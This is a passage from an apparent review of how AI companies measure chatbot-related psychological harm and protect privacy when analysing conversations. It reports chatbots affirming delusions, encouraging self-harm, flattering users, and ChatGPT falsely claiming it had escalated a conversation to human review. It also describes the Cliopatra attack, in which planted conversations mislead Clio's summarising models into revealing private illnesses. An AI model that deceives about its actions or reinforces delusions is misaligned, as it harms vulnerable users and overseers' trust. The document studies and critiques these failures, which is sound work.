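Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail or explaining why it included these categories but not others, such as substance abuse. It also objected that the company had not committed to regular updates. OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable because its definitions and tools would change. The warning is reasonable, but a company that improves its classifier can still run the old and new versions on the same sample to show readers how much of a change in the results comes from the new classifier.

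The 2025 estimates are not current because they describe users of a model that OpenAI has since replaced. A year later, the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Separate figures for teenagers are useful because an average across all users can hide a much higher rate in one age group.

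### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic has published much more about how it measures a harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied almost 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

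A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential, as when Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion potential, as when a user relies on Claude to decide whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential, as when a user has Claude script every message to a romantic partner and sends the messages unchanged.

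A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of potential and on four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, such as the user's vulnerability or attachment to Claude.

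Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe problem, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Rates varied widely by topic. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. If software development made up a larger share of Claude conversations, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for relationship conversations stayed the same.

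The researchers also found signs that the harm had actually happened, in 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for distorted actions. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Most users with distorted beliefs expressed no regret and appeared to still hold them. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because people who regret something may never return to tell Claude. That is plausible, but false alarms raise the measured rates, and the researchers could check these particular classifiers on only a handful of real examples.

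The test of the main classifiers was better, but still small. A person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level can still matter a great deal, such as when a moderate case is rated severe.

The 0.076% figure corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Haiku let through. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the conversations it received from Haiku as severe, its mistakes alone could account for the whole figure. A test on 50 conversations cannot rule that out, because even if Opus made no such mistakes in the test, its error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The published confidence intervals account only for sampling error, not for rating mistakes. Haiku introduced an error in the other direction. In a check on 5,000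 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Some of the classifier's mistakes were visible in the results. It was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also flagged people who had told Claude to call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise. The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the rates, because an error would have to affect relationship advice much more than programming to create a gap that large. This could happen to some extent, since personal conversations give a classifier more to misread.

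### Conversations chosen because of harm

A random sample contains few severe cases, and usually only one conversation from each person. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on long chat histories from 19 people reportedly harmed psychologically by using a chatbot. Many of them came from a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers left out histories that showed no sign of delusion. One participant came to believe they had discovered a new branch of mathematics. Another, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

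The histories contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check each message for them. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. It labelled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or suggesting that the chatbot was sentient, and 37.5% as giving the user or their ideas grand significance.

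The researchers chose participants who had been harmed, so none of these percentages is an estimate of how common delusions are among chatbot users. One participant's history supplied 31% of the messages, so the percentages are not averages across the 19 people either. The study also had no comparison group. If chatbots flatter untroubled users just as often, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 people became deluded.

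Moore and colleagues did publish their classifier's errors, which makes it possible to try the correction on real data. They compared Gemini's labels with the majority view of three human raters on 280 randomly chosen messages, ten for each behaviour. Gemini found the behaviour in 49 messages (17.5%), but the human raters found it in only 25 (8.9%). Gemini was right about 19 of its 49 flags, a precision of 39%. Its sensitivity was 19 out of 25, or 76%, and its specificity was 225 out of 255, or 88.2%. The formula then gives:

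(0.175 + 0.882 − 1) ÷ (0.76 + 0.882 − 1) = 0.089

This necessarily matches the human figure, because the error rates come from the same 280 messages. It shows that a classifier can agree moderately well with people overall and still roughly double a rate. Halving all the published percentages would be wrong, though, since accuracy varied widely between behaviours and ten random messages are too few to correct the figure for any one behaviour.

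Two of the researchers read every message flagged in the most serious categories, and upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones. They had set a stricter threshold for these categories, which reduces false alarms but probably misses more veiled remarks. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%. They encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases, although the paper gives the figure as 17% in one passage. The sample was small and chosen for harm, but the results show that such failures happen, which is enough reason to fix them.

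The histories also suggest which behaviours deserve further study. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations lasted more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to become romantic. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave models 589 conversation histories from 18 of the participants and examined their responses. Because the users' words stay fixed, differences between the responses come from the models, but the test cannot show how any user would have reacted to a better answer.

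### Scoring the replies instead of the user

Even clinicians find it difficult to judge from a few messages whether someone is deluded or dependent. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) propose that developers look only at what the AI system writes. They define eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm. In four, the system claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life history. In the other four, it encourages attachment by appealing to its own needs, presents itself as better than human company, promises to always agree with the user, or helps to invade someone's privacy.

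A reply in which the system begs the user not to leave, saying it enjoys talking to them, would count as encouraging attachment. The classifier does not have to determine whether the user is lonely, amused or writing fiction. The developer also directly controls the replies, so it can act on what it finds.

To train their classifiers, the researchers generated 47,062 replies with several models and labelled them with other model calls. In the best system, a simple statistical model picked out replies that might contain one of the behaviours, and a large language model then judged only those. On replies that a person had labelled, this system had an average precision of 86% and a recall of 76%.

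The 86% precision would not carry over to ordinary traffic, because the test set contained an unusually large share of positive examples. If 0.2% of ordinary replies contained a behaviour, a classifier with 76% recall and 99% specificity would be right about only about 13% of the replies it flagged. A developer therefore has to measure precision again on the kind of conversations it plans to monitor.

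The researchers tried their system on several collections of real conversations. It flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of 6,237 chatbot replies from the delusion histories, but in only 1.5% of 10,066 replies from WildChat, the public collection of more ordinary conversations. The 1.5% figure is puzzling because the two-stage system flags a reply only if the language model also flags it, yet the researchers report that the language model alone flagged just 0.4% of the WildChat replies. Random variation between runs seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. On either figure, the rate in the delusion histories is at least about ten times the WildChat rate, but this gap may partly reflect the different models and users in each collection.

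Role play also complicated the estimate. In conversations with Replika, the companion chatbot, the language model alone flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. Most of these contained stage directions, such as the character taking the user's hand. These could be a harmless convention or a misleading claim, depending on how the user understands them, which the classifier was designed not to assess.

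Akpinar and colleagues do not offer their flag rates as prevalence estimates. They checked samples of flagged replies but did not search representative samples for missed cases, so they could not calculate recall on real traffic. They also did not know what happened to the users. They did find that the behaviours cluster. In the delusion histories, if one reply encouraged attachment, the next was 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to do the same. A developer could therefore look for runs of flags, since one affectionate sentence probably means little.

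Whether the eight behaviours cause harm is a separate question that needs experiments. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, chatbots that claimed feelings left people sadder when conversations ended, but did not worsen their emotional health on average. This supports treating such claims as a risk factor for attachment more than it supports treating every flag as a sign of psychological damage.

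### Detecting a problem and acting on it

Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He used freely available classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT. According to Futurism, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness.

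*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that these percentages come from a sample of 200 messages. It is hard to know how unusual they are without the rates for ordinary conversations, since a classifier for agreement might also flag a chatbot that is helping someone with a recipe. But they do show that OpenAI had a tool that could detect the behaviour. It is unclear whether the company was running it on live conversations at the time.

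Brooks also reported the problem himself, but that did not help either. When he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, it replied that it was escalating the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support staff about the severe psychological impact of the experience. They sent instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and, after he complained, general advice about AI errors. Better classifiers would not have changed these replies, because there was no route from a report of serious harm to someone who could investigate it.

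Acting on a flag also requires more accuracy than counting flags. Analysts can subtract the expected number of false alarms from a total without knowing which flags were wrong, but a company that calls someone's parents or the police has to be right about that person. In the worked example at the start of this section, more than half of such calls would be mistakes.

Human reviewers can filter out the mistakes, but there are a daunting number of cases to review. For a person to review each of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, OpenAI would need 2,400 reviewers for that category alone, assuming each could handle 500 cases a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. Automatic responses are faster, but they can fail too.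 Chakarian's article covers a report that ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal teenagers had failed to alert their parents. A company should therefore measure how many real cases its classifiers caught, how many led to a suitable response, and how quickly.

### What would show that the system caused the harm

A prevalence figure cannot show whether a chatbot harmed anyone. Some people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT would have been just as suicidal without it, and some may have felt better afterwards. The figure could also understate harm, because people harmed by a chatbot may stop using it, which would lower the share of distressed users. To establish cause, researchers need to estimate what would have happened to the same people with a different system or none.

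Companies often begin by comparing records from before and after a change. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. If the company measured both versions in the same way, this is evidence that the replies improved, but it does not show that users became less distressed. OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and begun to send sensitive conversations to safer models, so even if users' distress had fallen, a simple before-and-after comparison could not have shown which change was responsible.

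Anthropic does not keep ordinary Claude conversations long enough to study trends, so Sharma and colleagues at the company used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

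The new models may have contributed, but the increase took several months, and a change in the model's behaviour should show up almost at once. A shift towards riskier subjects could not explain all of the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who left ratings may also have changed. If better models gave programmers fewer failures to complain about, personal conversations would make up a larger share of rated conversations.

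A comparison group makes a before-and-after study more convincing. Suppose the share of users flagged for emotional reliance falls from 0.20% to 0.15% after an update, but from 0.20% to 0.19% among similar users who have not yet received the update. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the update accounts for about 0.04 percentage points of the fall. That assumption is risky when users choose whether to update, since the most enthusiastic users will probably update first.

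Companies can avoid the problem with a staged release, in which they choose at random which accounts get the new version first. This turns an ordinary product launch into an experiment. It also makes classifier errors less damaging, because the false alarms affect both groups:

difference in flagged rates = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, a true increase of 0.05 percentage points would appear as 0.045. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity would hardly change this result, although the same error doubled the prevalence estimate in the earlier example. The classifier must work equally well on both versions, however. If the new model talks more about feelings, the classifier might produce more false positives even if the model's effect on users hasn't changed.

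A large company also has enough users to study rare outcomes. An experiment would need about 290,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% of users with 80% power. No university could recruit that many for a trial, but they would make up less than one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users. The experiment would compare only two versions of a chatbot, so it could not show how either compares with having no chatbot. It would also have to run long enough for a harm such as dependence to develop.

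The choice of outcome matters as much as the random assignment. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update compared groups of users, but it measured whether they liked the new version. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A company that judged a staged release by user ratings could therefore mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

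Linked surveys can provide better data on outcomes. A company could invite a random sample from both groups to answer questions about their sleep, relationships and well-being before the new version arrives and again some months later. With their consent, it could match the answers to their usage records. The surveys would reveal changes that people never mention to a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed voice users and compared their answers with their usage, but it questioned each person only once and did not randomly assign participants to groups.

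As with dropout in a trial, the people in the worst state may be the least likely to answer a survey. Usage records can show whether people who did not reply had been flagged more often than those who did.

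## Protecting privacy when conversations are analysed

A company that matches survey answers to usage records has to handle conversations about debt, illness and suicide. The conversations most useful for finding harm are often the ones people would least want a stranger to read. A safety team needs to know when a man tells a chatbot that he hears voices, but he could lose his job if his employer found out.

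Such disclosures are common. Tamkin and colleagues had a model check 5,000 raw Claude conversations, and it found details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation in about 10% of them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a broader definition of personal information and found it in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Companies can hide these details by summarising conversations and reporting only on large groups, but this may also remove details that would have revealed a harm.

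### Clio's four protections

Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic, has four layers of protection. The invented man who asked whether his mother could have ibuprofen with her blood thinner might also have mentioned her name and village.

1. The model that summarises his conversation has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one person who asks the same thing 500 times does not get a cluster of their own.
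3. The model that writes the cluster's title and description also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model audits the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Clio's developers could not prove that its privacy protections work, because mathematical guarantees are hard to apply to free text. They tested the protections with an auditor model that rated text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). They accepted ratings of 3 or higher, where 3 meant that details might narrow the search to a few thousand people. The auditor rated about 10% of raw conversations 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of their summaries. Almost all cluster descriptions got a 5, and the rest got a 4.

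These results depend on the auditor's accuracy. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the developers had made the unsafe examples by adding fictional private details, such as names and addresses, to safe descriptions. Such examples are a good test of whether the auditor detects names, but a weaker test of whether it detects combinations of details, such as an age, a symptom and a rare disease, that together point to one person. The test on 5,000 conversations also didn't involve anyone trying to defeat the protections.

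Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several layers of protection could fail on the same conversation, and that the protections may hide important clusters, including some about public figures. The minimum cluster size hinders research on harm the most, because it would hide a new and dangerous belief shared by three users.

### Attacks on conversation summaries

Researchers can test for leaks by planting canaries, unique strings that should never appear in the output. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, put invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings into 3,000 artificial conversations, then clustered the conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, canaries leaked in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleting strings that looked like identifiers stopped every leak, but cut the number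 of published clusters from 54 to 32.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the deletion filter included patterns designed to match the canaries. Mehta notes that such a filter would miss a description of someone's job and home town. Clio paraphrases conversations rather than quoting them, so it should avoid the worst of these leaks unless someone manipulates its models.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *Cliopatra* that such manipulation is possible. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, not Anthropic's live system. Their 100 targets were invented patients, whose model-written conversations were mixed with about 1,000 real ones from the public WildChat collection. To learn each patient's disease, the attacker submitted conversations designed to land in the same cluster as the patient's and to mislead the models that summarised that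 cluster.

The researchers assumed a well-informed attacker, who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom and had a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker also knew Clio's settings, could open accounts, and could read the published descriptions. In the strictest version of the test, the attacker named a disease only when a description seemed to reveal it:

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Patients for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were right |
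|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

A strong language model given the same facts about the patients, but not Clio's output, guessed the right disease 22% of the time. The widely quoted figure of 65% comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude and runs Clio on it, so 17% is more relevant.

Larger samples gave more protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 other conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. However, all the attacker's answers were still correct, so even at an average risk of 2%, some patients had their illness revealed.

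Across the four families of models, the attack produced 163 descriptions that gave away a disease, and the final audit rejected none of them. The auditor gave more than half the top mark for privacy, often on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender were ordinary details. The test on which it had earlier scored 98% did not measure this weakness.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publication. By their account, the company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring tighter limits on access to Clio and better filters for sensitive content in conversation summaries and cluster descriptions. The researchers doubt that these measures will be enough, because no filter catches everything and an attacker can disguise the leak. On the blog *Ted is writing things*, the privacy specialist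 Damien Desfontaines says he held back from criticising Clio's approach earlier because nobody had demonstrated a real-world risk.

### Letting outsiders study Claude conversations

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot that let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR use Clio to study Claude conversations. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups received descriptions of clusters and counts of answers, but not the conversations themselves.

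Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it. According to Anthropic, they removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, not counting the set of Oxford results they withheld as misleading. They kept most descriptions of misuse but cut those that explained how users had got around the safeguards. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential business information and information that would help people break its rules, and the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

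The pilot produced findings without anyone outside Anthropic reading private text. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in more than half of the conversations. But Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive, partly because of the repeated privacy reviews.

Before publishing the groups' data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. They also received a threat model, which sets out the attackers that the protections should withstand. It was based on the "motivated intruder" in British data protection guidance, a competent person who uses any public source to identify somebody. The specialists identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description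 contained distinctive phrases from the software.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations. The specialists worked from finished clusters, so they could not have tested such an attack. Anthropic later published a threat model, and an updated version discusses the attack. Anthropic considers it possible but far too difficult for the reward. Anthropic reveals the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling and then get past human reviewers.

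Sampling is the strongest of these defences. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 50 planted conversations in the sample has to submit about 50,000. Even then, the target's conversation has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being sampled. The defence is weaker for research on harm, which often begins by filtering for a narrow subject. If only a few thousand conversations a month mention a particular illness, a study of that illness might include most of them.

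Anthropic also treats the person who plants conversations and the dishonest researcher as separate attackers. But a researcher on the project, or a friend of one, could plant conversations knowing the question and perhaps the dates in advance. Annamalai and colleagues worry about this combination, and note that malicious groups have reportedly submitted conversations on a large scale before. The audit is therefore good evidence that a reader of the published data cannot easily identify anyone, but not evidence about planted conversations.

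Anthropic responded to the audit mainly by planning to require many more users per cluster. That would make both kinds of attack harder, but it would also hide more of the rare harms.

### Differential privacy

Withholding categories below a minimum size does not always hide small numbers. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. A reader can work out that one user showed high frustration even if the company withholds that category. A reader who knows enough about the other 99 users can then learn something about the remaining one.

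Differential privacy addresses the problem by adding carefully measured randomness, so that the published result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Suppose a procedure M runs on two collections of data, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

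and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which some methods set to zero.

Suppose an attacker knows that 99 conversations in a collection are about bankruptcy and wants to find out whether a neighbour's is the hundredth. An exact count would reveal the answer, so the company adds a random whole number to it. That number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on. The probability that the company publishes 100 is therefore 1/3 if the neighbour's conversation is included and 1/6 if it is not. The ratio is 2, so e^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. If the attacker began with even odds, seeing 100 would make them 67% sure that the conversation is included, and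 no other result would make them surer either way.

The same calculation shows what other values of ε allow in the worst case, with δ set to zero:

| ε | Most that one result can raise a 50% suspicion to |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51% |
| 0.69 | 67% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 17 | More than 99.9999% |

These are upper limits on what an attacker could learn, and a real attack may reveal much less. The protection also makes counts less accurate. An error of two or three hardly matters in a count of 10,000 conversations about homework, but it can turn a count of four conversations about a new kind of delusion into one or seven.

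### What URANIA keeps and loses

Researchers at Google applied this method to conversation summaries in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Their system groups conversations by meaning, as Clio does. It adds randomness when it finds cluster centres and when it counts the conversations near each centre, and it drops clusters whose noisy count is too low.

For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The conversation about ibuprofen might contribute "medication" and "safety". URANIA adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's description without seeing any conversation. The mother's name cannot appear in the description unless it is on the list. Even if hidden instructions mislead the first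 model, it can only choose the wrong keywords.

The fixed list also removes detail a safety team may need. The terms "medication" and "safety" could describe either a careful question about drug interactions or a conversation in which the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose.

The noise causes further losses. Liu and colleagues compared URANIA with a simplified version of Clio on the same public conversations. At the weakest privacy setting (a total ε of about 17), URANIA produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72.3% of the topics the simplified Clio found. At the strongest setting (a total ε of about 5), it produced about 300 clusters and covered 7.8%. The first small step towards stronger privacy cut the number of summaries by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. The researchers could not tell which topics had disappeared, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for unusual harms.

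A language model comparing pairs of summaries from URANIA and another system chose URANIA's 62–70% of the time, perhaps because they were shorter and more focused. But when it scored the systems separately, both averaged under 1.4 out of 5, so its choices are weak evidence that either system's summaries were useful.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of URANIA. With ε at 25, the attacker's accuracy fell to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. An ε of 25 gives almost no formal privacy guarantee, yet the noise made many of the attacker's answers wrong. With ε at 50, the attacker was still right every time against the version that used Qwen.

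Much stronger privacy settings are practical when the sample is huge and the subject is common. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used URANIA to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. The researchers published roughly 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, without looking at any image or individual prompt. The noise added for privacy ruled out precise comparisons of some measures, such as request length. The study described popular uses such as birthday cards and product photographs, so it does not show that the same setting would reveal rare abuse.

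Its guarantee also covers each conversation separately, not all of a person's conversations together. The limit on ε grows in proportion to the number of conversations a person has in the sample. For someone with 50 conversations, an ε of 0.04 becomes 2, which could raise a 50% suspicion about that person to 88%. Heavy users, who most concern researchers studying emotional dependence, therefore get the weakest protection. Liu and colleagues describe protection at the level of the whole user as an open problem.

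A newer method, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), recovers some of the lost detail. Clusters and keywords do not show how two attributes are related, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. A harm researcher might want to know whether chatbots agree more readily with users who seem distressed. SHIP sorts each conversation by several attributes, then uses differential privacy to publish an artificial table that preserves many of the relationships between them. On WildChat, it answered factual questions about the data more accurately than the best earlier method, by 12.7 percentage points on average. But analysts have to supply their questions in advance, which makes SHIP less suitable for finding unexpected harms.

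### What anonymised histories still reveal

Differential privacy protects a published result, but not the conversations themselves if a company or researcher shares them after deleting the names. Zaman and Garimella tested how much such conversations reveal, using the chat histories of 1,057 of the ChatGPT users who had donated their data. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts, then asked the model Llama-3.3-70B to infer each user's country, gender and age group from the rest.

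The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The first 5% of a history already contained most of the clues to country and gender. The score for country may overstate how much style and subject alone reveal, because the model may have seen place names. The paper's introduction says that the researchers removed place names and other named entities, but its methods section suggests that they did so only to measure disclosures. The language of a conversation also helps to identify the country, since Brazilians, for example, often write in Portuguese.

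Learning that a user is a young woman in Nigeria can help someone with other information about her narrow their search, though these details alone do not identify her. Wrong inferences can also do harm. The model misidentified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users, often as American or British. It placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age group. It tended to infer that users who asked technical questions were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American.

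These errors matter for monitoring as well as for privacy. If a company used a similar model to estimate whether older people were more likely to follow bad medical advice, it could wrongly conclude that hardly any older people used its chatbot. Asking a sample of users for their age would be more reliable, but would mean collecting more personal data.

### Consent, opt-outs and retention

The people who donated their histories to Zaman and Garimella knew that researchers would study them, whereas most people whose conversations a company analyses have only accepted its terms. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that the company may share aggregate results with outsiders or the public. Anthropic gives participants in its interview studies more specific terms, telling them that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use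 Claude, and may share their study data with outside researchers or journalists, subject to choices they make during the session.

Neither kind of consent covers everyone whose information appears in a conversation. The man who asked about ibuprofen could agree to share his own words, but his mother, whose illness he described, had no chance to consent.

Letting people opt out respects their wishes but can bias the results. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users are in serious distress, a rate of 1%. If 40% of them and 10% of other users opt out of analysis, the records will contain 600 distressed users and 89,100 others. The measured rate will be 0.67%, and a larger sample will not correct the error. An opt-in system can cause the same bias. In Anthropic's pilot, METR's sample of coding sessions came only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its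 models. These consumers may work differently from those who refused.

Mehta warns that publishing narrow or stigmatising clusters could discourage users from asking about domestic violence, addiction or their immigration status. Those problems would then appear less common than they are, and the users would lose whatever help the chatbot might have given them.

Deciding how long to keep conversations involves a similar trade-off. Deleting them early limits what a thief, a court or a prying employee could obtain, but it can also hide harms such as dependence on a chatbot, which may take months to develop. According to Plushcap (2025), which summarises company blog posts, Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep data for five years if users of its consumer plans opted in. It would use the data to train models and improve its classifiers for harmful use.

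Longer retention lets companies follow the users who agree to it, but a change in the rules can look like a change in behaviour. If many people with private troubles leave the sample after a new policy, the measured rate of distress will fall even if nobody feels better. Companies could help readers judge this by publishing the share of users that each exclusion removes, and by comparing simple facts about included and excluded users, such as how often they use the chatbot, without reading what the excluded users wrote.

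## Who runs the evaluations and when

The people who evaluate an AI system usually work for the company that built it. They depend on the developers for early access to the model, and their findings may delay a product their colleagues have spent months on. Their position in the company affects what they can see and whom they can warn, and how early they get the model affects how much they can still change.

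### Google DeepMind's arrangement in 2024

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini Ultra, then its largest model. To improve the model, its developers regularly ran development evaluations on checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model, and looked at how each one handled categories such as hate speech. The company also ran assurance evaluations to inform the decision to release the model. These covered the most critical categories and used prompts that the developers could not see.

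Hiding the prompts from a model's builders guards against data contamination, in which test questions get into the training data and the model learns the answers. It also guards against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimize for it. Suppose a chatbot encourages delusions in response to 40 of 200 test prompts, and the builders train it on those prompts until it fails on only 4. Colleagues then write 200 new prompts, and it fails on 30. The failure rate has fallen from about 20% to 15%, but the rate on the original prompts is 2%. For the same reason, evaluators should tell the builders which category the model did badly in, but not share the prompts.

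In a study with people, the evaluators would have to hide the tasks and the outcome measure from the builders. Builders who knew that a release depended on a particular loneliness questionnaire could train the chatbot to talk about the subjects in it, and scores might improve without participants seeing more of their friends. Studies with people are also too slow for routine evaluation during development, because builders produce new checkpoints faster than participants can try them.

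Senior experts on Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the company's work on ethical and safety grounds, while a separate council dealt with extreme risks. The councils could also request research. For instance, after reviews of early models that combined text with images, researchers developed better tests for discriminatory bias in how a model describes pictures and videos. Before the first Gemini release, the Responsibility and Safety Council met to learn what the assurance evaluations measured, so that its members could later interpret the results.

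The company's Human Behavioural Research Committee reviewed evaluations that involved people. It looked for protections for raters, who might have to read disturbing material, such as special training, the right to opt out, limits on working hours and a living wage. Members of such a committee know the company's products, but they work for the same company as the researchers whose plans they review. The committee's purpose is to protect participants, so its approval doesn't mean that a study is well designed or that the company will publish the results. An institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics committee, approved OpenAI's 28-day trial with the MIT Media Lab.

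Teams normally piloted a test first to check that it measured what they intended. They then revised most tests several times with the builders and subject experts. Expert red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, and independent partners outside the company also tested Gemini. The outside testing took computing capacity and engineers' time, but Weidinger and colleagues thought its insights would have been hard to get any other way.

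Most of these arrangements were for testing the model alone. The safety teams relied mainly on automatically graded benchmarks, and the human participants were mostly raters and adversarial testers. The 2024 paper describes experiments on how AI affects its users as an addition to existing evaluation methods, and notes that several leading laboratories had begun running them.

Google has since changed some of the bodies involved. Google DeepMind (2025) still listed the Responsibility and Safety Council as a reviewer of ethics and safety assessments. According to Google's 2026 *Responsible AI Progress Report*, DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and a Futures Council with senior Google staff as members also reviews them.

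### Dividing the work between organisations

In their 2023 survey, Weidinger and colleagues proposed dividing evaluation work by their three layers. Model developers have the main responsibility for testing capabilities because they know the model best and have the most control over it. Application developers are best placed to study human interaction and may also hold the usage data. Governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study systemic impact because they have specialist knowledge and public data, and governments have a long-term duty to oversee public safety. The divisions are not strict, as independent auditors should also test capabilities and outsiders may be well placed to study how people use AI in high-stakes fields.

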